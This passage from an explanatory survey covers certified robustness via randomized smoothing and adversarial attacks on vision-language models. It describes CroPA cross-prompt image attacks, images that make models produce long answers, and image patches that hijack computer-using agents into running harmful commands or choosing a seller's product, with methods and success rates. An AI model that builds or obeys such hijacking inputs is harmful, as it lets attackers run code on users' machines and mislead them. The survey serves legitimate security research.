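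*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the theorem concerns the true probability, which researchers can only estimate from a sample. They usually classify 100 noisy copies of the image to choose the label, then 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on its probability. There is a 0.1% chance that this bound is too high. For a lower bound of 0.9, the classifier must label about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "cat". Even if it labels all 100,000 "cat", the lower bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

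The guarantee applies to g, so a developer who wants it has to use g, which requires many noisy copies of the image for every prediction. In the group's experiments, certifying one ImageNet picture took 109.5 seconds on a graphics card.

### Choosing the noise for each picture

More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the picture. It also reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, describe a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22% when the noise level σ rose from 0.12 to 1, while its accuracy on ships was still 68%.

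Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, proposed choosing σ separately for each picture. A picture that f classifies easily can take a lot of noise, while one close to the boundary between two labels can take only a little. Their method, DDRS, starts from the σ used in training and adjusts it by gradient ascent to make the certified radius as large as possible:

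σ_x = the σ that maximizes (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here p_B is the probability of the second most common label. With only two labels, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the expression reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Raising σ increases the first factor but usually narrows the gap between the labels, so an intermediate value is best. The best σ was 0.368 for one picture, compared with a fixed setting of 0.5, and 0.423 for another, compared with a fixed setting of 0.25.

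DDRS doesn't change f's weights, so it works on already-trained networks. Developers can also use it to set the noise during training. The table shows certified accuracy, the percentage of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least the stated radius. All the networks were trained on pictures with added normally distributed noise, as in the work of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

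| Dataset and noise | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 79.9 | 58.3 | 40.1 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, per picture when certifying | 77.2 | 64.5 | 47.8 | 27.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, per picture in training too | 79.8 | 66.5 | 50.4 | 29.1 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, fixed | 66.6 | 58.2 | 49.0 | 37.4 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet, per picture when certifying | 67.8 | 61.4 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 23.4 |
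| ImageNet, per picture in training too | 67.4 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 41.8 | 25.0 |

Each figure is the best from several noise levels, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. For instance, the 79.9% on CIFAR-10 comes from a network with σ = 0.12, which certified no pictures at a radius of 0.5. The largest fixed σ on CIFAR-10 was 0.5, so the sampling limit capped the certified radius at 3.8 × 0.5 = 1.9, which is why the figure at a radius of 2 is zero.

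Alfarra and colleagues reported improvements over the strongest baseline of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, but their tables show smaller gains. The best fixed-noise results at that radius were 46.7% on CIFAR-10 and 54.6% on ImageNet, from a method that adds adversarial training. The best results with per-picture noise were 52.8% and 58.8%, which is 6.1 and 4.2 percentage points higher.

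### Ellipsoids and rotations

DDRS still adds the same amount of noise to every pixel of a given picture. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) let the amount vary between pixels as well. The certified region is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball, and it can extend further in directions where larger changes leave the classification the same. Bibi and Torr were again co-authors.

Their proof is shorter than the one based on the worst classifier. Take the probability that g assigns to any label and apply Φ⁻¹ to it. The result can't change by more than 1 when the picture moves by one unit, if distance is in units of the noise. When the picture moves by d, the leading label's value therefore falls by at most d and the runner-up's rises by at most d. The leader stays ahead until d reaches half the gap between them. With noise σᵢ on colour value i, the certified region is

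√( Σ δᵢ² / σᵢ² ) ≤ r, where r = ½ · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

The ellipsoid extends rσᵢ from the picture along colour value i. If every σᵢ is the same, it is a ball with the same radius as before.

A two-pixel image shows the advantages and drawbacks that using an ellipse can have. Suppose there are two labels and the leading one has probability 0.9 under either kind of noise, so r is 1.28.

| Noise on the two pixels | Reach along each pixel | Certified area | Worst-case radius |
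|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.64 and 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 and 2 | 0.32 and 2.56 | 2.58 | 0.32 |

The ellipse has twice the area of the circle, but its worst-case radius is half the circle's radius. If an attacker changes the first pixel by 0.5, the circle still guarantees the label, but the ellipse doesn't.

To avoid this trade-off, ANCER maximizes the ellipsoid's volume while requiring it to contain the best ball DDRS found. Eiras and colleagues report volume as a "proxy radius", which is r times the geometric mean of the noise levels. The proxy radius equals the ordinary radius for a ball and is 0.91 for the ellipse above.

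ANCER improved the worst-case radius as well as the volume in most tests. On ImageNet, using the largest ball inside each ellipsoid, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 56% with fixed noise, 59% with DDRS and 70% with ANCER. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 51%, 62% and 77%. (The set-up differed from that of the original DDRS study, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier table.)

But the algorithm solves only a relaxed version of its problem, and larger volume did not always bring better worst-case protection. With one training method on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 fell from 40% with DDRS to 34% with ANCER, although the average proxy radius rose from 1.01 to 1.48. In another test, on ImageNet, which measured perturbations by the sum of the absolute changes, the average proxy radius rose from 0.73 to 1.51 but the average worst-case radius stayed at 0.73, so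 the extra volume did not help against an attacker who can choose any direction.

ANCER's ellipsoids line up with the pixel axes because that requires less computation. The proof also covers tilted ellipsoids, which *RANCER* (2023), by Taras Rumezhak, Eiras, Torr and Bibi, uses. Tilting can help when a harmless change, such as brightening the whole picture, affects many pixels together.

A small rotation can change many pixel values by a large amount, so balls and ellipsoids of this size don't cover it. *DeformRS* (2022), by Alfarra, Bibi, Naeemullah Khan, Torr and Ghanem, therefore adds the noise to the deformation instead of the pixels. For rotations, it classifies many copies of the picture, each turned by a random angle, and takes a vote. The same formula gives a radius in degrees. If the random angles have a standard deviation of 10° and "cat" gets 90% of the vote, the certificate covers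 rotations of up to about 12.8° either way. The certificate treats two successive rotations as equal to one rotation by their sum, which is only approximately true for a grid of pixels. The method also covers shifts, changes of scale and more general distortions.

### Why neighbouring pictures break the proof

The standard proof compares two clouds of noise of equal width, one around the original picture and one around the altered copy. DDRS and ANCER choose the noise separately for each picture, including the altered copy. If the original gets σ = 0.5 and the copy gets σ = 0.45, the clouds have different widths and the proof no longer applies. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) makes the same objection to methods whose noise depends on the input.

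Even a small difference in noise level matters when a picture has thousands of colour values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a total length of about 27.7 and rarely differs from that by more than 1. With σ = 0.45, the length is about 24.9. A classifier could therefore distinguish the two levels almost every time from the amount of noise alone, and could label the same picture "cat" at one level and "dog" at the other. A real classifier is unlikely to do this, but the certificate is based only on the vote, so it has to hold for every classifier that could have produced that vote.

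Súkeník and colleagues worked out what a valid certificate would require when the noise level, σ, differs between a picture and its neighbour. The worst classifier then has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one, and its probability of error depends on the number of dimensions. They calculated how far σ can drop from the picture to its neighbour before certification becomes impossible. If the leading label has probability 0.999, the neighbour's σ must be at least 95.3% of the picture's own on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.4% on ImageNet.

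These are minimum requirements, and a useful radius requires even closer noise levels. With constant noise of σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 picture with a probability of 0.999 has a certified radius of about 1.5. With varying noise, certifying even a radius of 1 requires every possible picture within that distance to have a σ of at least 95.3% of the original's. DDRS places no such limit on how quickly σ changes.

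Súkeník and colleagues also built a version that meets the requirements. Their σ depends on a picture's average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours in the training set and changes very slowly from one point to the next. The method certified more pictures than constant noise at low noise levels, such as 0.12 and 0.25, but generally did worse at higher ones. It made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on clean pictures, and numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) concluded that the method did not notably improve certified accuracy over constant noise.

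They also proved a more general limit. For a given picture, noise level and vote, varying the noise elsewhere never gives a larger certified radius than keeping it constant. Any benefit has to come from finding a better noise level for each picture, and the slow rate of change limits how much the level can be adjusted.

### The memory repair

The current version of the DDRS paper acknowledges the problem and adds a memory. The system stores each picture it has classified, along with its label and certified ball. It then compares every new picture with the stored ones:

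- If the new picture lies inside a stored ball with a different label, it takes the stored label, and the system shrinks its ball to fit inside the stored one.
- If the new picture lies outside, but its ball overlaps a stored ball with a different label, the system shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap.
- Otherwise the system stores the new picture, label and ball unchanged.

The system is built so that it can never contradict a certificate it has already issued. However, its memory grows with every picture, which makes each new prediction slower. Its answers can also depend on the order in which pictures arrive. Eiras and colleagues, whose ANCER uses an adapted version of the memory, suggest that it suits offline applications where speed isn't critical.

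In the DDRS experiments, the memory never had to change a label or shrink a ball. Alfarra and colleagues suggest this is because test pictures are much further apart than the certified radii. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the experiments never tested this repair, because an attacker's picture is deliberately close to the original and an ordinary test set contains no such pairs. The published accuracy figures use the unadjusted radii from the standard formula, calculated as if the noise chosen for each picture applied everywhere.

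The dependence on order is a serious weakness when there is an attacker. If the system has already classified the original cat picture and stored its ball, an altered copy that falls inside the ball gets the label "cat". But if an attacker submits only the altered copy and the system has never seen the original, the memory contains nothing to correct a mistake, so the system may answer "dog" and certify that answer. With constant noise, the guarantee holds whether or not the system has seen the original.

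Súkeník and colleagues called the original results of DDRS and ANCER "not trustworthy" because the method behind them was invalid. They also considered the memory inadequate, saying it had the same problems as an earlier method that divided the image space into regions and gave each region its own noise level.

The criticism applies to only part of the work. The formula for ellipsoids is valid as long as every picture gets the same set of noise levels, and branch and bound doesn't use noise. But the certified accuracies of DDRS and ANCER hold only for a system with a memory that processes each original before any altered copy, so they shouldn't be compared with results for constant noise as if the guarantees were equally strong.

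The original claim that one noise level can't suit every picture has held up better than the proposed fix. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that noise can vary between pictures if it is constant within each certified region. This answers the objection, because a picture and every altered copy covered by its certificate then use the same noise. The method built on this result outperformed earlier approaches with input-dependent noise at most radii, and it did well at both small and large radii, which a single noise level can't do.

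### Ensembles, confidence and the remaining gap

Two later projects examine what certificates can cover besides a single classifier's label. *Certifying Ensembles* (2023), by Petrov, Eiras, Amartya Sanyal, Torr and Bibi, studies classifiers that combine the outputs of several others. It introduces S-Lipschitzness, which limits how quickly a classifier's scores can change by specifying a set S of permitted slopes. Unlike a single numerical limit, the set can allow faster change in some directions than in others. The theory gives conditions under which an ensemble of robust classifiers is more robust than any of its members, and others under which it is less robust.

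*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), by Emde, Francesco Pinto, Thomas Lukasiewicz, Torr and Bibi, deals with a classifier's confidence in its answers. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An attack can make the confidence misleading without changing any labels, so a certificate for the label isn't enough for a user who relies on both the label and the confidence. Emde and colleagues derive worst-case bounds on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. They also compute approximate bounds on the expected calibration error, another common measure. The group has since extended certification to text, where the set of possible outputs is far larger.

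Guaranteeing stability still lowers the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers a lot. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 71% at a radius of 0.5. They used constant noise and a diffusion model that removes it before a strong classifier labels the picture. By then, the best ordinary classifiers were right on about 90% of clean pictures, roughly 20 points higher.

The radius is also very small. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, and a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over all of them changes each by a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Changing every value by 8 steps, the limit in many of the attacks described earlier, gives a length of about 12. In the experiments of Eiras and colleagues, classifiers with fixed noise and standard noise training had a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3.

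## Can one altered image mislead a vision-language model whatever it is asked?

An image classifier has one fixed task, so an attacker only has to make it fail at that task. A vision-language model takes its task from the prompt, the text that comes with the image. One user may ask how many people are in a photograph, and another may ask for a caption. An attacker who plants an altered image usually can't know what users will ask about it, and a perturbation tuned to one question often fails on a different one.

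In *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single altered image could mislead a model under any prompt. All four researchers, including Torr, worked in the Torr Vision Group. They called this property cross-prompt transferability; only the prompt changes, while the model and image stay the same. Their method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), makes such images much more effective. Other researchers have since confirmed this but disagree about how large the advantage is.

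### Making the prompt work against the image

All the attacks in the study are white-box. The attacker chooses a target text T and looks for a perturbation that makes the model answer T. The loss L is low when the model gives T a high probability. The obvious way to cover several prompts is to add up their losses:

min over δᵥ of [ L(f(xᵥ + δᵥ, x₁), T) + … + L(f(xᵥ + δᵥ, xₖ), T) ], with ‖δᵥ‖∞ ≤ ε

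Here f is the model, xᵥ is the image, δᵥ is the change to the image, and x₁ to xₖ are the prompts. PGD can minimize this sum much as it minimizes the loss for a single prompt. But the perturbation may overfit, working on these k prompts and failing on others.

CroPA also changes the prompts while it computes the perturbation. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Nobody can change a typed word by a hundredth, but an attacker with the model's weights can change its embedding by any amount. CroPA uses this freedom to make the attack harder for itself:

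min over δᵥ of max over δₜ of L( f(xᵥ + δᵥ, xₜ + δₜ), T )

The change to the prompt embedding, δₜ, raises the loss, making the target text less likely, while the change to the image, δᵥ, lowers it. The algorithm alternates between the two, updating the image more often than the prompt. At the end it discards δₜ and keeps only the altered image, so the attack doesn't change the user's prompt.

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the attacker optimizes the altered image instead of the network's weights, and prompts take the place of training pictures. Adding prompts is like collecting more training data, and perturbing them is like training on the hardest variation of each example. An image that still produces the target text under these perturbations should also produce it under many prompts the attacker never tried.

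In a further parallel, CroPA only approximates the worst change to each prompt, so it can't guarantee that an image will mislead the model on every prompt in a given set. The only evidence that the image works across prompts is its success rate on a sample of them.

Luo and colleagues offer two observations on why the method works. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the embeddings, the perturbed prompts hardly overlap with the originals and cover a wider area than the originals and a second set of prompts combined. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but not how much space they occupy. More informatively, when the team converted each perturbed embedding back to the nearest token, they always got the original word. CroPA therefore tests the image against embeddings that no typed prompt can produce, because they lie between words. This may be why adding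 more ordinary prompts doesn't have the same effect.

### How well it works

The team attacked three models with public weights: OpenFlamingo-9B (an open version of Google DeepMind's Flamingo), BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The last two are related but use different language models. The photographs came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and the budget was 16/255. The team used four types of prompt: questions that could apply to any picture, questions about the particular picture, requests to classify it, and requests to caption it. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's answer matched the target text exactly.

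The main target was a single word meaning the answer is unknown. The table shows the attack success rate (%) for this target, averaged over the four prompt types. "Fixed" means the attacker left the prompts unchanged.

| Prompts used to build the attack | Flamingo, fixed | Flamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, fixed | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 44 | 34 | 60 |
| 5 | 56 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| 10 | 62 | 74 | 71 | 86 |
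| 50 | 57 | 75 | 70 | 90 |
| 100 | 60 | 77 | 69 | 92 |

Using five prompts instead of one helps a lot. Beyond ten, adding more fixed prompts doesn't help, while CroPA still gains a few points. On both models, CroPA with five prompts beats the simpler attack with 100, so its advantage can't come just from using more text.

Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With ten prompts on Flamingo, CroPA succeeded on 98% of the questions about the particular picture and 92% of the general questions, but on only 70% of the classification prompts and 34% of the captioning prompts. Captioning was easier to attack on BLIP-2, where the rate was 84%.

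Halving the perturbation limit to 8/255 cut CroPA's overall success on Flamingo from 74% to 45%, while doubling it to 32/255 added only one percentage point. Randomly rotating the altered image before the model processed it lowered success to 70%. This is a poor result for the defence because the attacker hadn't prepared for the rotation, and other image filters lost most of their protection once attackers accounted for them.

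An untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model's answer differs from its answer to the original photograph, was surprisingly no more effective overall than a targeted one. Untargeted CroPA with ten prompts succeeded 74% of the time, the same as its rate on Flamingo for the exact target word. On the general questions, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 92% on Flamingo and 86% on BLIP-2 for the target word. A model would rarely give that word for an unaltered photograph, so nearly every targeted success would also have counted as an untargeted one. The untargeted figure for these questions therefore probably understates how easy the models are to mislead.

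The attack rarely works on an image or model other than the one it was made for. The success rate was close to zero when the team added the perturbation to other photographs, and at most 8% overall when they tried an altered image on a different model.

### The reproduction, claim by claim

In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments. The team, from the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee, had no contact with the original team. They ran the original code and settings on 50 images, which tested whether the published code produces the published results. This is a less demanding test than rewriting the method from its description. The code for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP crashed and needed substantial repairs. They reported that they had reproduced all four claims they tested, but their data support some more strongly than others.

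They first tested whether CroPA works for various target texts. The table compares the two studies' overall success rates on Flamingo, in percent. Each cell gives the rates for one fixed prompt, ten fixed prompts, and CroPA with ten prompts.

| Target text | Luo and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A word meaning "no answer" | 22 / 62 / 74 | 29 / 61 / 77 |
| An apology | 36 / 69 / 83 | 36 / 73 / 80 |
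| An expression of doubt | 17 / 31 / 55 | 23 / 39 / 50 |
| Praise | 27 / 59 / 71 | 31 / 62 / 70 |
| A remark about lateness | 21 / 60 / 70 | 25 / 59 / 69 |
| An abstract noun | 37 / 75 / 87 | 40 / 79 / 87 |

The reproduction closely matches the original. The three methods rank in the same order in every row, and every CroPA figure is within five points of the original. But CroPA's average lead over ten fixed prompts is smaller, at 10 points instead of 14.

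Success rates for captioning were low again. With the expression of doubt as the target, CroPA succeeded on 0.1% of captioning prompts, compared with the 17% Luo and colleagues had reported. Mittal and colleagues suggest that it is harder to make a model produce targets with no clear visual meaning. But the abstract noun had the highest success rate of all, and elsewhere they endorse the original conclusion that the target's meaning doesn't matter.

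The second claim, that CroPA does best for any number of prompts, held up on Flamingo. The fixed-prompt attack levelled off below CroPA, as it had in the original.

The third claim was that success keeps rising towards a stable level as the attack runs longer. That was true of the average over the four tasks, but success on individual tasks went up and down, even with the original code and settings. Mittal and colleagues say this contrasts with the original results, yet still label the claim "reproduced". "Partly reproduced" would be more accurate.

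The last claim concerned worked examples. Flamingo lets a user supply other images as examples before the real question, which changes the context the attacker prepared for. With two such examples, CroPA's success fell from 77% to 66%, still above the fixed-prompt attack's 57%. The original drop was smaller, from 74% to 70%. On captioning, CroPA's success fell from 42% to 3%.

### A table that repeats itself

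Mittal and colleagues also proposed improvements to CroPA, most prominently a new starting point. CroPA starts from random noise or the unaltered photograph. Their version uses an image generator to draw a picture of the target text, then starts from a perturbation that makes the model's image encoder represent the photograph similarly to that picture. They reported that this raised overall success on BLIP-2 by 6 to 15 points across five target texts.

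The BLIP-2 table behind this claim most likely contains rows copied by mistake from the Flamingo table. For two of the five targets, the "no answer" word and the apology, all 16 task results for CroPA and fixed prompts match the Flamingo results to four decimal places. Two models with different designs would not match on all of them by chance. Two more fixed-prompt rows in the BLIP-2 table each share three of their four task results with a Flamingo row for a different target.

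These repeats affect the size of the improvement, because the two copied targets show the largest gains.

| Target text | CroPA, as listed for BLIP-2 | With the new starting point | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No answer" word (repeats Flamingo) | 77.1 | 89.8 | 12.7 |
| Apology (repeats Flamingo) | 79.9 | 94.6 | 14.7 |
| A violent word | 84.3 | 92.6 | 8.3 |
| Praise | 81.9 | 87.6 | 5.7 |
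| Remark about lateness | 85.4 | 93.3 | 8.0 |

Without the two suspect rows, the gain is 6 to 8 points. Luo and colleagues had measured 86% on BLIP-2 for the "no answer" target, also with ten prompts. The gain over that figure would be about 4 points, not 12.7. The error also means that the reproduction firmly confirms CroPA's results only for Flamingo.

*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea of an informed starting point, which it cites as earlier work. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues trained a small network to produce the starting perturbation, and this raised the average success of three recent attacks by 7.4 to 15.3 points on six open models. They used one captioning prompt throughout, so their results don't show whether such images also work when the user asks something else.

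### A rival method and conflicting scores

In *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested CroPA on more targets. They noticed that its images keep some of their original meaning. In one case, the model used the target word in a sentence about the horse in the photograph. Their Contextual Injection Attack (CIA) makes the target likely in the answer, and adds two terms to the loss that also make it likely at the positions where the model processes the image and the question.

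The table shows their average success rates over a range of target words, 21 of them on BLIP-2, again with a budget of 16/255.

| Model | One fixed prompt | Many fixed prompts | CroPA | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 37.0 | 47.1 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 28.3 | 38.6 | 40.5 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA | 4.9 | 26.3 | 33.9 | 59.1 |

A separate group also found that CroPA beats fixed prompts on all three models, though its lead on InstructBLIP is only 2 points. On LLaVA, another open model, fixed prompts did better than CroPA when the target was a common object, 67.7% to 52.9%.

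Yang and colleagues also found that the kind of target matters. CroPA's success rate on BLIP-2 was 82% for common objects, 68% for harmful objects and 53% for words they call emotional, which include "yes" and "no". Luo and colleagues had thought the target's meaning was unlikely to matter, but they had tried far fewer targets, and almost none were names of objects.

Success rates vary a lot between studies. For the "no answer" word on BLIP-2, CroPA succeeded 86% of the time in the original study and 56% in that of Yang and colleagues. The gap is even larger for CIA, which scored 83.5% on BLIP-2 in its inventors' tests but 37.0% in those of Mittal and colleagues, below their own figure for fixed prompts. The studies used different targets, which may explain part of this, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as much as their own. In all three studies, the researchers' own method scored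 highest. The finding that perturbing the prompt helps is therefore much more reliable than any particular success rate.

*GhostPrompt* (2026) later reversed the problem, searching for a single text prompt that stays effective with many different images.

### A fixed phrase is not harmful help

Luo and colleagues also used three words for violence or self-harm as targets. CroPA succeeded 84% to 90% of the time, which they connected with jailbreaks. Mittal and colleagues went further, writing that their improved attack could get past a model's safety mechanisms with one of these words as its target.

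The experiments don't show that CroPA can jailbreak a model. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker something new, such as working instructions, whereas CroPA makes a model repeat a short text the attacker already has. A violent word on its own doesn't help anyone do anything, and the reproduction limited the model's answers to five tokens. BLIP-2's language model, OPT-2.7b, is also a plain text predictor without safety training, so it has no refusals to overcome.

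Attacks can force longer targets, but not reliably. In the original study, CroPA forced one five-word sentence 79% of the time and two refusals, of three and four words, less than half the time. It beat fixed prompts by 2 to 8 points on these three targets. Useful harmful instructions would run to hundreds of words, and the attacker would already need to know them to set them as the target.

CroPA does threaten the reliability of the answers. Someone could publish a photograph that looks normal to people but produces wrong answers for almost everyone who asks a model about it. Luo and colleagues also suggest a benign use: people could alter their own photographs so that a model always answers that the information is unknown, to stop others from using it to extract details such as an address. For now, either use requires the weights of the particular model that people will ask.

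### Images that make a model ramble

The same tools can also make a model use more time and energy, which both rise roughly in line with the length of its answer. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024), Gao, Bai and colleagues, including Gu and Torr, perturbed images to make the model's answer as long as possible. An attacker could use such images to overload a service.

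The attack is again white-box and uses PGD with a budget of 8/255, but its loss has no target text. The loss combines three aims: to lower the probability of the token that ends an answer, to make the model less certain about each next token, and to make its internal representations of the tokens more varied. The last two matter because a model that keeps producing its usual sentence tends to stop at the usual place. On BLIP-2, optimizing for each aim alone lengthened captions from about 9 tokens to between 104 and 140, and optimizing for all three together lengthened them to 227.

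Gao and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 images from each of two datasets. They reported that answers became 7.87 times as long on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet. These are ratios of averages over all four models, which differed a great deal:

| Model, on MS-COCO | Tokens, original image | Tokens, altered image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 32 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 26 |
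| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 2.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 7.1 |

The largest ratios come from models that normally write very short captions. For BLIP-2, the time per image rose from 0.4 to 8 seconds and the energy from 16 to 322 joules. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on caption length.

The extra text was also mostly wrong. The share of objects in BLIP-2's captions that weren't in the picture rose from 12% to 52%. An operator can limit the amount of extra text by capping the length of answers. The cap in the experiments was 512 tokens. A much lower cap would be easy to set for captions, but in a general chatbot it would cut off legitimate long answers.

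## Can an image on the screen take over a computer-using agent?

CroPA makes a model repeat text that the attacker already has, which causes little harm by itself. But a computer-using agent executes part of what it writes, so an attacker who can make it write a chosen command can run that command on someone else's computer.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) showed in *MIP against Agent* that an ordinary-looking image on the screen, which they call a malicious image patch, can take over a computer-using agent. Other groups, also using the models' weights, have since hijacked agents with their own images, but the attacks succeed much less often when researchers count only real effects on the computer.

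### From screenshot to action

A computer-using agent works in a loop. It takes a screenshot and passes it to a screen parser, a program that finds the buttons, icons and text. The parser draws a numbered box around each item and writes a list of descriptions. A vision-language model then receives the boxed screenshot, the list, the user's task, general instructions and notes on earlier steps. It writes its reasoning, a plan and the next action in a fixed format. Ordinary software extracts the action and executes it as a click, a keystroke or a piece of code, and the loop starts again.

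The attacker controls only an image that the agent will capture in a screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues tested a desktop background and a post on the social network Bluesky. In both cases the patch filled about one-seventh of the screenshot.

Attacking an agent through an image on its screen is harder than uploading an altered image directly to a model, where the attacker controls every pixel. The rest of the screen contains icons or other people's posts, which the attacker can't change or predict. Screenshots store colours as whole numbers, so the attacker has to round the perturbation after every optimisation step. The agent also resizes the screenshot to fit the model's input, which can blur out fine changes. Aichberger and colleagues accounted for the resizing by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of it.

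The parser is another obstacle because it has no usable gradient. The researchers ran it on the unaltered screen, kept its boxes and descriptions fixed, and attacked the screenshot with those boxes drawn on it. This works only if the perturbation doesn't change the parser's output and no box overlaps the patch, since a box would cover the attacker's pixels. The researchers checked regularly and found that the parser never placed a box on the patch.

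The attacker's aim is to find a change to the patch that makes the model write the harmful command, without changing what the parser finds:

min over δ of L( f( t, q(s′ + δ) ), y )

with δ = 0 outside the patch, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and g(s + δ) = g(s)

Here s is the screenshot, g is the parser, s′ is the screenshot with the boxes drawn on it, and q is the resizing. The model f also receives the text t, which was between 3,900 and 6,200 tokens long in the main tests. The target y is the full text of the command, and L is the loss for that target, as in the cross-prompt attacks. Aichberger and colleagues minimized this loss with PGD, first for a single task and screen and then for many at once.

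### Results in Windows Agent Arena

They ran the tests in Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's environment for testing agents on Windows tasks, with Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models. The two harmful commands were 33 and 52 tokens long, much longer than the targets of a few words in the cross-prompt study. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the command exactly.

The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for the 11-billion-parameter model. The ranges cover both commands and, except in the last row, both settings. Without sampling randomness, the model always picks the most likely next token, while with it, the model picks each token at random, weighted by probability.

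| Patch and test | Without randomness | With randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Made for one screen and task, tested on the same | 100 | 100 |
| Made for one screen and task, new tasks on that screen | 57–100 | 31–66 |
| Made for one screen and task, new screens | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on many, new screens and tasks | 100 | 75–90 |
| Trained on many, new screens and tasks, unseen parser | 40–98 | 24–71 |
| Trained on many, new screens at a later step (Bluesky only) | 42–67 | 38–45 |

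A patch made for one desktop stopped working when the icons were moved. Training a patch on every combination of 12 tasks and 12 screens fixed this, but the new screens were fairly similar to the training screens. They showed the same background with the icons rearranged, or the same post at the top of a different feed, and the patch stayed in the same position.

In the later-step test, the user asked for a summary of the latest content on Bluesky. The agent had to open a browser and find the site before it could capture the patch, and by then its notes contained text the attacker hadn't prepared for. With full randomness, the agent reached the site in only one of five runs, so the figures in the last cell probably come from a single run.

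Aichberger and colleagues also trained one patch on three Llama models together. On new screens and tasks, it succeeded every time when the models generated output without random sampling, and more than 90% of the time with sampling. It failed on a fourth Llama model that they had left out of the training.

### Does one success in a million matter?

Aichberger and colleagues concede that an attack can work only if the agent comes across the patch and uses a model the attacker built it for. They argue that even rare success would matter, because if agents become as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers.

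The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every agent has the same small chance of being taken over. In the experiments, the patch worked most of the time on some models and hardly at all on another. The number of victims therefore depends mainly on how many people use agents with a model whose weights the attacker has. If most people use closed commercial models, which Paren considers largely out of reach of such attacks for now, the overall rate could be far below one in a million.

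Agents built on open models are still a realistic target. Companies can use many of these models commercially, as they are or after further training, and an attacker can test a patch privately before publishing it.

Aichberger and colleagues also describe what they believe is the first demonstration of a computer worm for such agents, in which a hijacked agent would pass the image on to other agents. They report no experiments that tested this.

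### What other groups found

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, studied a subtler kind of harm. A user asks an agent to choose a product from an online shop, and a dishonest seller has altered one product photo. The seller doesn't know where the photo will appear or which products will surround it. Instead of forcing a particular output, the attack increases the share of the model's visual attention that falls on the photo. (Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the next token.)

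When the photo was altered within a budget of 8/255, agents using four open models chose the seller's product from among five 83.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the unaltered photo. Seip and Hein also tested a direct attack on the output, modelled partly on the Oxford work. With the same technical improvements as their own attack, it succeeded 61.1% of the time. Writing "Choose this product" visibly on the photo worked 35.5% of the time. On a mock booking site with eight listings, the average success rate of Seip and Hein's own attack fell to 50.5%, ranging from 25.5% on GLM-4.6V to 89.4% on Qwen3-VL.

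In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to the Oxford set-up. They trained their own patches to make agents run harmful terminal commands and measured success at three stages, with 120 cases for each of five open models. The perturbation budget was about 32/255, larger than in most of these studies.

| Model | Wrote the command (%) | Software accepted it as the action (%) | Command had its intended effect (%) |
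|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
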